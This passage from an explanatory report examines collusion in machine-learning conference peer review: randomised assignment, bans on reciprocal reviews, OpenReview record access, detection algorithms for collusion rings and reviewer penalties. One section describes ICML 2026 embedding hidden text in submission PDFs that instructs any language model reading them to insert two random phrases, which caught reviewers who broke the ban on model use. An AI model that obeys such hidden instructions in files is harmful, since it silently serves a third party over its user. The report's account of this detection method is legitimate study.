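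A cap is less effective against a ring, because it limits each member's chances separately. If two allies each have a 50% chance of getting a paper, and the draws are independent, at least one gets it 75% of the time. Li and colleagues calculate that to keep a 20-member ring's chance of getting an ally assigned to a paper below 10%, a conference could grant each ally's bid no more than 0.55% of the time. If that cap applied to everyone, a paper with four reviews would need over 700 possible reviewers, many of whom would know little about its subject.

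Caps used in practice have been far looser. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) reports a cap of 52% for senior reviewers at AAAI 2022. *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (Xu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) reports that several AAAI conferences have used the method and that OpenReview offers it.

The original method also lets program chairs set a lower cap for particular pairs, such as a reviewer and an author who used to work together. A lower cap would suit old ties that the conflict-of-interest rules don't cover, since former colleagues could still review each other occasionally but couldn't count on it. Xu and colleagues say that conferences have used only a single cap for everyone because choosing separate ones is too much work.

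They also improved the method. With a 50% cap, the software may give two reviewers a 50% chance each of getting a paper and leave out a third who is equally good. The improved version gives less credit for each further increase in a reviewer-paper pair's probability, so the software spreads the chances among all three. NeurIPS used this approach in 2024 and 2025.

Randomness also makes it harder for strangers who trade reviews, like Ana and Ben, to tell a partner's bad luck from cheating. In Xing and Brian's simulation, randomised assignment cut the success rate of the most sophisticated colluders' bids from 67% to 31%. Partners would then have to forgive about six misses in a row to avoid ending too many honest partnerships, but if they forgave more than five, a partner would gain by no longer bidding. The deal therefore fails, while honest reviewers' matches lose only 3.2% of their quality.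 This is a good argument for randomising assignments, and for publishing the cap so that colluders know about it. The added uncertainty matters less to old friends, who may trust each other anyway.

### Banning reciprocal reviews

A conference can ban two-cycles, in which two authors review each other's papers in the same round. The ban prevents either author from returning the favour directly at that conference. Honest two-cycles are rare, so the ban has almost no downside.

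The ban on two-cycles is also easy to get around. Three people can review each other in a circle without creating a two-cycle, and longer cycles are much harder for software to rule out. A favour in one direction isn't a cycle, so Ana can help Ben now and Ben can help Ana at the next conference. In Xing and Brian's simulation, the ban reduced the success of ordinary pairs' bids from 31% to 26% and barely affected larger rings.

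AAAI has tightened its rules on two-cycles, in which two people review each other's papers. *Matching Papers and Reviewers at Large Conferences* (Leyton-Brown, Mausam and colleagues, 2022) describes the AAAI 2021 system, which penalised two-cycles that came from mutual bids but did not forbid them. AAAI (2026) says it has received reports and supporting evidence of people coordinating bids outside the platform. For its 2027 conference, it bans two-cycles from mutual bids in its main assignment runs. It heavily penalises other two-cycles but still allows them, since two specialists in a narrow subject may be the best reviewers for each other's papers.

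### Trusting bids less

Organisers can also ignore bids that look suspicious. Leyton-Brown and colleagues discarded all bids from any reviewer who had made fewer than nine positive ones, because someone who bids on only one or two papers may be targeting them. They could tolerate some false alarms, since most papers had plenty of other qualified reviewers. The rule does not stop a colluder who also bids on enough other papers.

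NeurIPS went further in 2025 by giving all bids less weight, but there is no published figure for how much this alone reduced match quality. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* shows that colluding authors and reviewers can manipulate the text matching even without bids.

Randomised assignment helps here too, because the cap applies no matter how a reviewer obtained a high score. The attack that Xing and Brian cut from 67% to 31% included manipulated text matching, and a ban on two-cycles alone left the attack almost unchanged.

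### Keeping connected people apart

Diversity rules make it harder for a group of friends to dominate a paper's reviews. AAAI 2021's assignment system favoured choosing reviewers from different regions and penalised assigning past co-authors to review the same paper. These were preferences, not guarantees, and a single friendly reviewer could still be assigned. Leyton-Brown and colleagues report that these preferences reduced average match scores only marginally. ICML 2022 and two other AI conferences later adopted all or part of the system.

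Jecmen and colleagues tested a strict version that never assigns two people from the same group to one paper. With groups of 15 people, it caused no loss beyond that caused by the 50% cap.

AAAI 2021 also used publication records to look for undeclared ties between reviewers and authors. It barred reviewers from handling papers by anyone they had published with in the past five years, or had ever written more than six papers with. It also inferred who had supervised whom, and barred people who appeared to share a supervisor from reviewing each other's papers. These rules catch more old ties than the three-year co-authorship rule at NeurIPS, but still miss friends who have never published together.

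### Dropping the highest and lowest scores

A trimmed average leaves out the highest and lowest scores. Li and colleagues found that it removed 31% of a ring's advantage in pools of 50 people.

A trimmed average, which drops the highest and lowest scores, does not remove all of the gain from a friendly reviewer. In the earlier example, the friendly reviewer changed a paper's scores from 5, 5, 6 and 5 to 5, 5, 6 and 8, which raised the ordinary average by 0.75. The trimmed average still rises from 5 to 5.5, because the 8 is now dropped as the highest score and the 6 counts. If two friends each give an 8, only one of those scores is dropped.

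Trimming happens after the reviews are in, so it doesn't affect match quality. But it discards half the scores on a paper with four reviews, including any from an expert who saw something the others missed. Area chairs at the main conferences also don't decide by averages, so a trimmed average would change only a number they may overrule.

### Combining the rules at full scale

The AAAI 2021 method becomes slow at the size of today's conferences. Cui and colleagues developed a faster method that combines randomness with penalties for two-cycles and co-authors. They compared it with earlier methods on an artificial conference of 20,000 papers and 22,000 reviewers.

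| Method | Match quality kept | Two-cycles from mutual bids | Co-author pairs on the same paper | Minutes to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matching | 100% | 86 | 163 | 10 |
| 90% cap only | 99.9% | 86 | 172 | 10 |
| Cap with extra randomness | 98.0% | 117 | 150 | 29 |
| AAAI 2021 method | 98.5% | 0 | 0 | 288 |
| Combined method | 97.4% | 1 | 21 | 18 |

A 90% cap has almost no downside because it hardly restricts anyone. The table also shows that randomness alone does not prevent two-cycles or keep co-authors apart, so a conference that wants either protection has to specify it in the assignment software.

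AAAI used the combined method in 2026 for 22,495 papers and 24,854 reviewers. Cui and colleagues report that in the first phase it kept 97.2% of match quality, removed all 950 two-cycles that ordinary matching would have created, and reduced co-author pairs from 1,028 to 158. A two-cycle is not proof of collusion, since honest specialists also bid on each other's papers.

The 2.8% figure may overstate the real loss. Match quality here is the total of weights that include the bids, so refusing a colluder the paper they bid on counts as a loss. But nobody has shown that a 2.8% lower total means reviews that are only 2.8% worse.

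### What happens when an area chair picks the reviewer

All the assignment rules above, from caps to penalties for co-authors, apply only to the software's matching, so they do not bind an area chair who replaces a reviewer by hand. If the chair invites a friend who accepts, neither a 50% cap nor the size of the reviewer pool makes any difference.

AAAI's ban on two-cycles covers only the main assignment runs. If organisers create a two-cycle later, for example by bringing in an emergency reviewer, they check the reviews for unusual or unsupported scores. This may deter crude favours, but the check happens after the reviewer has received the paper, and a moderately generous score may not look unusual.

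Organisers who randomise assignments may still change some of them afterwards. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* describes a 2021 workshop on differential privacy that used a 50% cap for 95 submissions. The organisers then changed three assignments by hand, possibly for good reasons, but the cap no longer protected those three.

Randomised assignment could even lead area chairs to replace more reviewers by hand. When the software passes over the best-matched reviewer, the area chair has a good reason to look for someone better, and an area chair who wants a friend to review the paper can give the same reason.

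## What records does reviewing leave, and who can see them?

OpenReview keeps a fairly full record of who reviewed which paper and what they wrote, but it usually doesn't record why an area chair chose a particular reviewer. Program chairs can see most of this record for their own year. Outsiders can see at most the reviews, without the reviewers' names.

### What an auditor would need

Suppose an area chair called Carla replaces a late reviewer with Dan, her former student. Dan writes a favourable review, Carla recommends the paper, and it gets in. Carla may have picked the best person available, or she may have wanted a friendly review. An auditor would need to answer five questions to judge her choice:

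| Question | What OpenReview holds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who else could have reviewed the paper? | The reviewer pool, with affinity scores, bids and workloads | Whom Carla considered, and who turned her down privately |
| Who suggested Dan? | The assignment or invitation | Who gave Carla his name, if anyone did |
| Why did she choose him? | Usually nothing | Her reason |
| What ties did Carla, Dan and the authors have? | Declared relationships, joint papers, shared employers | Undeclared friendships and past favours |
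| What happened to the paper? | Reviews, scores, recommendation and decision | What a different reviewer would have written |

### What OpenReview stores

OpenReview stores bids, affinity scores, conflicts and assignments as "edges", according to its guide *Edges*. An edge links two entries, such as a reviewer and a paper, and usually has a value, such as the affinity score. Each kind of edge has its own permissions, and a search returns only the edges the searcher has permission to see.

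Conferences can change many of these settings, but the usual arrangement is roughly this:

| Record | Who can see it during reviewing | What the public sees later |
|---|---|---|
| Bids and affinity scores | Program chairs, and area chairs when they edit a match | Nothing |
| Conflicts | Program chairs, and area chairs when they edit a match | Career histories, and relationships that people have not hidden |
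| Proposed match | Program chairs, and area chairs if the organisers allow it | Nothing |
| Manual changes and invitations | Program chairs, the area chair and the reviewer concerned | Nothing |
| Reviews | The area chair at once, then the paper's authors and other reviewers | All of them at ICLR, mostly those of accepted papers at NeurIPS |
| Changes to a review | The reviewer, area chairs and program chairs | Depends on the conference |
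| Discussion without the authors | The paper's reviewers, area chairs and program chairs | Nothing at NeurIPS |
| Emails sent through OpenReview | The recipient and the organisers | Nothing |
| Private emails and conversations | Only the people involved | Nothing |

OpenReview's staff run the system, so they presumably have technical access to everything except the private messages. They computed the conflicts for NeurIPS 2021 and later investigated fake reviewer profiles. It is less clear when they may read a conference's records without its organisers asking them to.

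The auditor could reconstruct much of what Carla saw when she looked for a replacement. According to *How to modify the proposed assignments*, anyone editing a match sees each reviewer's bid, affinity score, combined score, conflicts and number of assigned papers. ACL Rolling Review also lets area chairs sort candidates by seniority and research area. If 30 available people had higher scores than Dan, the auditor would have a reason to ask Carla about him. This would not prove much, because affinity scores miss some kinds of expertise and she may already have asked several of the 30.

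Changes to a review are also recorded. *Introduction to Edits* explains that users create, change and delete records through edits, each with a signature and a time. In its example, the program chairs, the paper's senior area chairs and area chairs, and the reviewer can read an edit to a review, but the paper's authors cannot. So the auditor might find that Dan raised his score an hour after Carla posted a comment, but the edits would not show whether she had also phoned him.

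Program chairs can read the discussion as well. When a reviewer writes to the area chair on OpenReview, NeurIPS also lets the senior area chairs and program chairs read the message, though it does not notify them. OpenReview also offers a live chat for each paper. According to *Live chat on the forum page*, all the paper's reviewers and area chairs can see the chat by default, as can the program chairs. But there is far too much text for a few people to read. In *OpenReview NeurIPS 2021 Summary Report*, McCallum, Bok and Beygelzimer count 101,112 confidential comments at that conference, nearly three for every review.

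Some records are visible only to program chairs. In 2021, NeurIPS asked area chairs to rate each review and let authors give feedback on reviews, but only the program chairs could see the results. An audit could therefore use Carla's rating of Dan's review, but competing authors would never learn of it.

*How to view messages sent through OpenReview* explains how organisers can search their conference's emails by recipient, delivery status and subject. A search would find Carla's formal invitation to Dan, but not the private email in which she first asked him.

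One NeurIPS rule brings private messages into the record. An area chair who relies on information from outside the written reviews, such as later correspondence with a reviewer, must tell the authors what it was. The rule depends on the area chair's honesty, and it covers the reasons for a decision but not for choosing a reviewer.

### How much a manual change reveals

When an area chair invites someone, OpenReview records the response. *How to modify assignments after deployment* lists the possible statuses as declined, pending sign-up, accepted and conflict detected. The guide does not mention a place to enter a reason for the invitation.

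Organisers could at least use these records to count how many reviewers area chairs pick by hand. Kim and colleagues give a partial figure for ICML 2026, where area chairs invited 486 of the 17,310 main-track reviewers (2.8%) during the reviewing period. The count probably leaves out reviewers who were already in the pool when an area chair moved them to a different paper.

The share may be much higher at ICLR. Its 2026 guide for senior area chairs says that software assigned three reviewers to each paper. Area chairs could replace two of them and had to add a fourth by hand. Area chairs who followed this rule chose between a quarter and three-quarters of each paper's reviewers. The conference averaged 3.9 reviews per submission, which suggests that most papers got a fourth reviewer.

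Even an exact count of manual choices would give only an upper limit on how many reviewers got the job through someone they knew, because an area chair in a hurry might take the next name on OpenReview's ranking.

### Public reviews, hidden names

According to *Another vivid example*, a post on the aritang blog, ICLR publishes all submissions and reviews but shows reviewers only under aliases. Outsiders can see that one reviewer liked a paper far more than the others did, and can look up its authors after the decision. But without the reviewer's name, they cannot check whether the reviewer had ever worked with any of the authors.

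The aliases may also prevent outsiders from following one reviewer across papers. *Introduction to Edits* gives an example in which the alias belongs to a single submission. If ICLR's aliases work the same way, a person who reviewed five papers appears under five different aliases. ICLR's area chairs are anonymous too, so an outsider can't collect all the papers Carla handled and check whether the reviewers she added were unusually generous.

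NeurIPS reveals less about rejected papers. McCallum and colleagues report that authors made only about 2% of them public in 2021, and describe this option as a way to expose problems with the review process. An author who suspects favouritism can publish a bad review their own paper received, but for comparison they would need the names of the reviewers who praised other people's papers.

Conferences have strong reasons to keep reviewers' names hidden. A student who recommends rejecting a famous professor's paper may later need a job from that professor, and ICLR received reports of threats and harassment after its reviewers' names leaked. But anonymity also shields reviewers who go easy on their friends' papers from questions.

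Even inside the conference, few people see all the relevant names. ICLR hides authors from area chairs, so Carla might know Dan well without knowing whether he has a tie to the authors. Like NeurIPS, ICLR relies on senior area chairs to spot missed conflicts, but each oversees about 15 area chairs and may know nothing about Dan's friendships.

### Why program chairs can't easily check

Program chairs have the names, but to find ties between people they rely heavily on what people declare in their OpenReview profiles. NeurIPS can reject an author's papers or penalise a reviewer over an outdated profile. Dan's profile should list Carla as his former adviser, so the program chairs could find that tie if they looked. If the two were just old friends, the chairs would probably find nothing.

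A single replacement is also weak evidence, even if the tie is known. Carla choosing the same three friends every year for five years would be stronger evidence, but program chairs normally serve for one year. When Cortes and Lawrence took over NIPS 2014, the conference had no history of who had reviewed when. Its software, CMT, did not keep a lasting profile for each reviewer, and some people accepted two invitations for the same year without noticing.

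This improved when NeurIPS moved to OpenReview in 2021. OpenReview already had profiles for about 228,000 researchers, which carry over from one conference to the next. Beygelzimer, one of that year's program chairs, praised the lasting profiles and the greater accountability in declaring conflicts.

But new program chairs can't necessarily search earlier years freely. In OpenReview's examples, each conference has separate edges for each year, with their own permissions. OpenReview also needed ICLR's permission to give the NeurIPS 2021 chairs a list of ICLR's accepted authors. Finding a habit like Carla's would probably require access to several years of data from several conferences.

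ICML keeps a list of people found to have broken its ethics rules and may show it to other conferences and journals that ask. NeurIPS may also share offenders' names with related conferences. These records would not include someone whose choices had only looked slightly odd each year.

Program chairs also have an awkward role in any investigation of an area chair, because they appointed that person and may be friends with them. If they find that Carla abused her position, they are admitting that they chose badly. NeurIPS nevertheless gives them the final decision in collusion cases. ICML allows its integrity chair or Oversight Committee to investigate instead, which is better, at least if the investigators had no part in choosing area chairs.

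Confidentiality rules make it harder to notice a pattern informally. ICLR's senior area chairs may not discuss their area chairs' submissions with one another unless the program chairs approve, because a colleague might have a conflict with one of the papers. A senior area chair who was suspicious of Dan would need that approval before asking the others whether he had turned up on other papers.

Privacy law may also restrict access, depending on where the people and organisations are. In a preprint on disclosing review correspondence, Liu describes a conflict between openness and the need for third parties' consent under European Union and Swiss law. This conflict matters most when publishing names or private messages. An internal audit may not need consent, because EU law lets organisations use personal data without it in some circumstances, such as when they have a legitimate interest that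 outweighs the person's own.

Privacy law does not necessarily require conferences to destroy the evidence either. Under TSV's *Model privacy policy*, a template for scholarly publishers from the Federation of Finnish Learned Societies, publishers in principle cannot erase peer-review data on request. ICLR says in its website's privacy policy that it may share personal information to enforce its rules or comply with a court order. The law is probably a bigger obstacle to outsiders who want reviewers' names than to program chairs who want to check their own records.

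### A rule that ICML could check

ICML 2026 had a way to catch reviewers who broke its rule on language models. Authors could require that reviewers of their paper not use these models at all. A looser policy for other papers let reviewers use a model to understand the paper or polish their writing, but not to judge the work.

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) explains how the organisers enforced the ban. They added text to each PDF, invisible to human readers, that instructed a language model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who gave the file to a model and pasted the answer into the review form would probably include both phrases without noticing. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instructions over 80% of the time.

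An honest reviewer was very unlikely to use both phrases by accident. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of even one false alarm among all the reviews under the ban. They also read every flagged review, in case the reviewer had found the hidden text and was commenting on it.

ICML flagged 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all its reviews and 1.5% of those under the ban. It deleted these reviews, and it removed 51 reviewers from the pool because it had flagged more than half of each one's reviews. Of the 506 people, 398 were reciprocal reviewers, and ICML desk-rejected the 497 papers that depended on their reviewing, about 2% of all submissions. The organisers first described all 506 as reciprocal reviewers, then corrected this on 26 March.

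One of the 497 papers was in Mao's batch. Mao and the other area chairs could not have enforced the ban themselves, because ICML did not tell them which policy each paper was under. But they had to deal with the papers that now needed new reviewers, so enforcing the ban may have led them to pick more reviewers by hand late in the process.

The hidden phrases caught only a minority of offenders. In an anonymous survey in July, after reviewing had ended, 165 of the 732 reviewers who said they were under the ban (22.5%) admitted using a language model. The survey excluded the reviewers ICML had caught, who were roughly 5% of those under the ban. If the respondents were typical of the rest, about 26% of reviewers under the ban broke it, and ICML caught about one in six of them. This estimate is rough because only about 7% of ICML's reviewers answered the survey.

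Under the looser policy, 91.5% of surveyed reviewers said they had used a model, but ICML found the phrases in only 2.9% of the reviews. The method missed so many because it mainly detected people who copied a model's answer. Someone who wrote their own review and asked a model to fix the grammar would also break the ban, but their review would not contain the phrases.

ICML could catch these people because it controlled the file they had to read, and because they carelessly left two phrases in their reviews that almost no honest review would contain. But if Carla asks Dan over lunch to go easy on a paper as a favour, his review may look just like one he would have written anyway. Unless one of them talks, the organisers can only look for unusual patterns in bids and scores.

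## Can collusion be detected from bids and scores?

Software can find some large groups of reviewers who bid heavily on each other's papers, but it misses most small rings and flags honest specialists. Its error rates at a real conference are unknown because researchers have no confirmed cases to test it on. A flag is therefore a reason to look more closely at someone, but not enough to punish them.

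Detection software looks for groups who bid on, review and praise each other's papers more than chance or shared expertise would predict. If it worked reliably, organisers could stop just those people from reviewing each other's papers without changing anyone else's matches, which randomised assignment can't do.

### Why honest specialists look like a ring

Reviewers who have arranged nothing can produce bids and scores that look much like those of a collusion ring. If ten authors at a conference all work on the same unusual kind of statistical model, they will probably bid on each other's papers, which they understand best and most want to read. They may also give each other high scores because they agree that the problem matters and that the usual methods are sound.

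Jecmen, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding*, counted how often this happens in two sets of bids that they assumed were honest:

- **AAMAS 2021.** These are real bids from a conference on autonomous agents, with 526 papers and 596 reviewers. Reviewers could opt out of the data. It does not show who wrote each paper, so the researchers picked three people with a declared conflict at random and treated them as the authors. This made 398 of the reviewers authors.
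- **S2ORC.** These are artificial bids by 2,483 reviewers, 984 of them authors, on 2,446 real computer science papers. Other researchers had generated the bids to resemble those at NeurIPS 2016.

The table shows how many groups of authors there were in which every member had bid on at least one paper by every other member.

| Size of group | AAMAS 2021 | S2ORC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,113 | 1,652 |
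| 4 | 455 | 1,234 |
| 6 | 13 | 520 |
| 8 | 0 | 54 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

Many of these groups overlap, since a group of six contains 15 pairs. Even so, with 1,113 pairs among 398 authors, the average AAMAS author had mutual bids with five or six others. Investigating every such pair could involve a large part of the field.

Looser groups are far more common. In the AAMAS data, roughly 300,000 groups of ten had at least 80% of the possible links between members, as did about 150,000 in S2ORC. Most of these groups must be the same people in slightly different combinations.

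### How large does a ring have to be?

To test detection, Jecmen and colleagues planted rings in both datasets. They picked authors at random and added bids between them until the group reached a chosen density. For a ring of $k$ people,

$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{links within the ring}}{k(k-1)}$$

where a link means that one member has bid on at least one paper by another. Ten people have 90 possible links, so a density of 80% means 72 of them. The researchers tried rings of 2 to 34 people and repeated each test 50 times. They also ran a version that counted bids on individual papers instead of links between people.

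All the algorithms looked for unusually dense groups, but they measured density differently. The simplest looked for the group with the most links per member. Another counted how many links a group had beyond a third of all possible links between its members. TellTail, which had previously found fake followers on Twitter, compared each group with what random rewiring of the network would produce. Fraudar, designed to catch fake product reviews, gave less weight to bids on papers that attracted many bids.

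The researchers scored each result by its overlap with the planted ring, calculated as the number of people in both groups divided by the number in either. If an algorithm returns ten people and five of them belong to a ring of ten, the overlap is 5/15, or 33%.

TellTail did best when the data consisted of links between people. This table gives the smallest ring for which its average overlap reached 80%.

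| Density of the ring | AAMAS 2021 | S2ORC |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14 people | 16 people |
| 90% | 18 | 18 |
| 80% | 22 | 20 |
| 70% | 30 | 26 |
| 60% | None up to 34 | 34 |

The algorithms mostly failed to detect smaller rings. When ten colluders bid on all of each other's papers, the best overlap was 31%, which an algorithm that Jecmen and colleagues had adapted to the problem achieved in the AAMAS data. In S2ORC, the same algorithm's overlap was close to zero. Rings that no algorithm could reliably find still got a member assigned to as many as 30% of their papers in AAMAS and 24% in S2ORC.

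A better algorithm might catch some of these rings. No honest group of ten in either dataset had all its members bidding on each other's papers, so a ring of ten that did was unusual, even though the software missed it. But more than a thousand honest pairs bid on each other's papers just as a pair of colluders would, and no algorithm can tell them apart using only who bid on whose papers.

Jecmen and colleagues suggest adding other information, such as the strength of each bid, past co-authorship and how well the paper matches the reviewer's work. A strong bid on a paper far outside the reviewer's subject would be more suspicious than one on a paper close to it. This helps less if the colluders specialise in the same subject, as they probably often do.

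The simulated conference in *CABAL* had rings of this kind, with 18 colluders among 140 reviewers. One algorithm flagged 89 people, including 16 of the colluders, so 82% of those it flagged were honest. When the researchers counted only the strongest bids, TellTail flagged about four people on average. About three of them were colluders, so it missed most of the 18.

### What an F1 score of 0.322 means

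Xing and Brian tested four detection methods on their simulated conference, where 5% of reviewers colluded. The methods looked for:

- reviewers whose bids did not fit together or suit their expertise;
- dense groups of mutual bidders;
- short cycles, such as two authors who bid on each other's papers;
- reviewers assigned papers that matched their past work unusually badly.

They set each method to flag at most 5% of honest reviewers and reported its F1 score, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged people who are guilty, and recall is the share of guilty people who get flagged. The formula is

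$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A perfect detector scores 1. The score is low if either measure is low, so a detector can't score well by flagging everyone or by flagging only one obvious offender.

The search for short cycles had the best result, 0.322. Its precision was 0.530 and its recall 0.232, so it missed about three-quarters of the colluders, and almost half of the people it flagged were honest.

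When Xing and Brian let the methods flag up to 10% of honest reviewers, the best score against simple pairs rose to 0.567. Only 6.8% of honest reviewers in the simulation had any mutual bid, so the software could flag everyone who had one. In a pool of 18,000, that would mean investigating about 1,200 honest people. Against the most careful colluders, no method scored above 0.228, even when allowed to flag more honest reviewers.

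The simulation may also make detection look too easy. Its honest reviewers rarely had mutual bids, while the average AAMAS author had several. This is partly because the AAMAS count includes "maybe" bids and gives each paper three authors, whereas authors in the simulation have one paper each. But real conferences also have papers with several authors and authors with several papers, so innocent mutual bids are probably more common there than in the simulation.

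F1 weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit a conference that is deciding whom to accuse. Against one type of ring, the search for unusual bids had an F1 of 0.079 because it found only 4% of the colluders, but everyone it flagged was guilty. A program chair might reasonably prefer that method to the one that scored 0.322.

### Recomputing the results without a group's reviews

*Detecting Collusion in Peer Review* (Rabinovitz, Gonen and colleagues, 2026), a newer proposal, uses scores instead of bids. It borrows an idea from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, in which each winner pays what their presence costs everyone else. The auctioneer calculates that cost by working out what would have happened without the winner. If the top bid for a painting is 10 and the next is 7, the winner pays 7, because the painting was worth 7 to the person who would otherwise have got it.

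Rabinovitz and colleagues remove all the reviews written by a suspected group and work out which papers the conference would then have accepted. Their first measure is how much the group helped its own papers:

$$\delta = 100 \times \frac{a_1 - a_0}{w}$$

Here $a_1$ is the number of the group's papers accepted with its reviews included, $a_0$ is the number accepted without them, and $w$ is the number of papers the conference accepts. If the conference accepts 800 papers and removing the reviews cuts the group's acceptances from 12 to 8, $\delta$ is 0.5.

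The second measure adds up how much the average scores of other people's papers rise when the group's reviews are removed, which would reveal an attempt to mark down rivals. The third is how widely the scores vary on the group's own papers, since a friend may give a 9 to a paper that a stranger gives a 4.

The software then calculates the same measures for 200 random groups of the same size. It flags the suspected group on a measure if at most one random group scores as high.

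Since organisers don't usually know whom to suspect, the researchers also built a search. It sorts reviewers into clusters by research interests and institution, picks the most suspicious clusters, and adds or removes one person at a time to make the result more extreme. It does this separately for each measure, then compares the three resulting groups.

The researchers tested the method on two sets of real scores, one from ICLR 2021 (2,594 submissions and 10,022 reviews) and one from a peer-review experiment where nothing was at stake (172 submissions and 136 reviewers). The collusion was artificial in both. Because ICLR hides its reviewers' names, the researchers also had to invent who had reviewed which ICLR paper.

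When the software was given the group to test, it usually detected rings of about 20 to 25 people. Finding a ring without being given the group was harder. In the ICLR data, a list of everyone who appeared in at least one of the three groups included about 80% of the colluders, but only about 55% of the people on it were colluders. A stricter list of people who appeared in at least two groups was over 90% correct for larger rings but included only about 20% of the colluders.

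The 55% figure can't apply to small rings. The longer list had about 150 names even when the planted ring was small, so for a ring of 30, at least 120 of those people must have been innocent. The stricter list passed the researchers' significance test consistently only when the ring had about 120 members, which is far larger than the pairs that people advertise for online.

Rabinovitz and colleagues state two main assumptions. Most reviewers must be honest, because a ring that made up the majority would define what normal scores look like. Colluders must also have similar academic profiles, or the search will not put them in the same cluster.

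The comparison with random groups also assumes that honest groups behave like random ones, which is harder to defend. Honest specialists often receive each other's papers and may like them, while random reviewers seldom receive each other's papers. The method limits false alarms to 1% per measure only when this assumption holds, and it doesn't hold for a close research community. The ICLR test could not reveal this problem, because the researchers had assigned the honest reviews at random. Program chairs could check for it by running the method on their real assignments.

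The software can accept the papers with the highest average scores, but it can't recompute what an area chair would have decided.

### Why most of the people flagged could be innocent

Even a fairly accurate detector wrongly flags many reviewers if few of them collude. Suppose a conference has 18,000 reviewers and 1% of them collude. A detector that catches 80% of the colluders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 144 colluders and 891 innocent reviewers.

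| | Colluding | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 144 | 891 | 1,035 |
| Not flagged | 36 | 16,929 | 16,965 |
| Total | 180 | 17,820 | 18,000 |

Only 144 of the 1,035 people flagged are guilty, or about 14%. The detector wrongly flags only 5% of honest reviewers, but they outnumber colluders 99 to 1. For 90% of the flagged people to be guilty, it could wrongly flag only 16 honest reviewers, fewer than one in a thousand.

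The share of flagged reviewers who are guilty depends heavily on how common collusion is. If 5% of all reviewers colluded, about 46% of those flagged would be guilty, but if only 0.1% colluded, fewer than 2% would be. We have no reliable estimate of the true rate, so a program chair can't say how likely a flagged reviewer is to be guilty.

The published results also depend on how common collusion is. In Xing and Brian's simulation, 5% of reviewers were colluding, and 53% of the people flagged by the best method were guilty. If only 1% had been colluding and the method had the same error rates, about 18% of those flagged would have been guilty.

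A second test would help if its errors were independent of the first's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 115 colluders and 45 honest reviewers among the 1,035 people already flagged, so 72% of the people flagged twice would be colluders. The real improvement could be much smaller, because an honest specialist who bids on colleagues' papers may also score them highly, and could then fail both a test of bids and a test of scores.

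ICML's hidden phrases were a much safer test for breaches of its ban on language models than mutual bids are for collusion. Agarwal and colleagues chose the phrases at random, so they could calculate the risk of a false alarm. Nobody can calculate that risk for mutual bids, which honest people also make for good reasons.

### What should organisers do with a flag?

Organisers have little time to investigate before they assign papers. At ICML 2026, area chairs could inspect the proposed matches six days after bidding closed. If each of the 1,035 flagged people took an hour to check, four program chairs would need more than six working weeks each. They could investigate more thoroughly after the conference, but by then the papers would already be published.

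A conference can still act on a weak suspicion if the action does little harm. Jecmen and colleagues mention blocking suspected colluders from reviewing each other's papers, which requires no accusation. An honest specialist would receive other papers, though authors in a small field might lose one of the few reviewers who understand their work. Rabinovitz and colleagues suggest keeping a watchlist for later conferences. That is riskier, because an innocent person could stay under suspicion for years without knowing it or being able to object.

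Rejecting papers or banning people needs much stronger evidence. A false accusation could cost a student a job, and rejecting a paper also punishes co-authors who may have known nothing about the alleged deal. Rumours may persist even after a successful appeal. Honest reviewers in small fields would probably suffer most, since their bids look most like a ring's. Jecmen and colleagues say program chairs should investigate a suspected ring manually and thoroughly before taking any action against it.

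The accused also need a real chance to reply. Honest reviewers can't prove they never made a deal, but they can show that they work on the paper's subject, that they bid on similar papers by strangers, or that they gave good reasons for their score. To do so, they need to know which bids and reviews look suspicious. This can conflict with anonymity, because an author accused of trading reviews can hardly answer without learning who reviewed their paper.

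When AAAI finds a two-cycle that its assignment rules let through, it treats this as a reason to look more closely at the reviews. A high score with a careful explanation is weak evidence of collusion, even if the two reviewers bid on each other's papers. A vague review that ignores an error the other reviewers found is more worrying, though the reviewer may just have been careless. Messages arranging an exchange would be much stronger evidence than either review.

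Investigations could eventually give researchers the confirmed cases they lack, if conferences recorded the outcomes and shared the data safely. The data would need to include people the conferences cleared as well as those they caught, so that researchers could measure false alarms. The confirmed colluders would still mostly be the ones who were easiest to catch, so a detector that found all of them might miss many others.

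### Favours that produce no mutual bids

None of these methods would detect an area chair who prefers friends. When Carla replaced a late reviewer with Dan, her former student, Dan didn't need to bid on the paper. Carla didn't need to have written it or to know who had. Dan may also have no submission of his own, so software that looks for mutual bids would find nothing between them.

Scores would not help much either. Removing Dan's review might change the decision on a borderline paper, but so might removing a stranger's. Rabinovitz and colleagues propose a method that looks for reviewers who help papers written by members of their own group, but Dan may have no connection to the authors if he is generous because he thinks Carla wants the paper accepted.

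## How could area chairs and reviewers be held to account?

Conferences now penalise reviewers who submit late or careless reviews, and in 2026 NeurIPS extended its penalties to area chairs. These rules do little about favouritism. If an area chair asks a friend for an emergency review, the friend can deliver three careful pages on time and still be too generous. Conferences would probably do more to reduce favouritism by recording why area chairs pick particular reviewers and letting people other than the program chairs study those records.

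### Penalties for late and careless reviews

NeurIPS doesn't let late reviewers see the reviews of their own papers, a rule that comes from KDD, a data-mining conference. Under the version that Koniusz and colleagues announced for 2025, the late reviewers' co-authors lose access too. In the worst case, they all have only the last two days of the seven-day reply period. NeurIPS now tells co-authors soon after submission which of them are reviewers, so they know whom to remind.

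Careless reviewing can lead to a heavier penalty. An area chair or senior area chair flags the review, and the reviewer gets a chance to fix it. If the program chairs confirm that serious problems remain, they can reject the reviewer's own papers. CVPR did this first, and ACL Rolling Review reports that the papers CVPR rejected would otherwise have been accepted. EMNLP, a large computational linguistics conference, followed in 2025 and also barred the rejected papers from the next ACL Rolling Review cycle.

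| Conference | Penalty | Aimed at | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 and 2026 | Withholds the reviews of a late reviewer's own papers | Late work | Not given |
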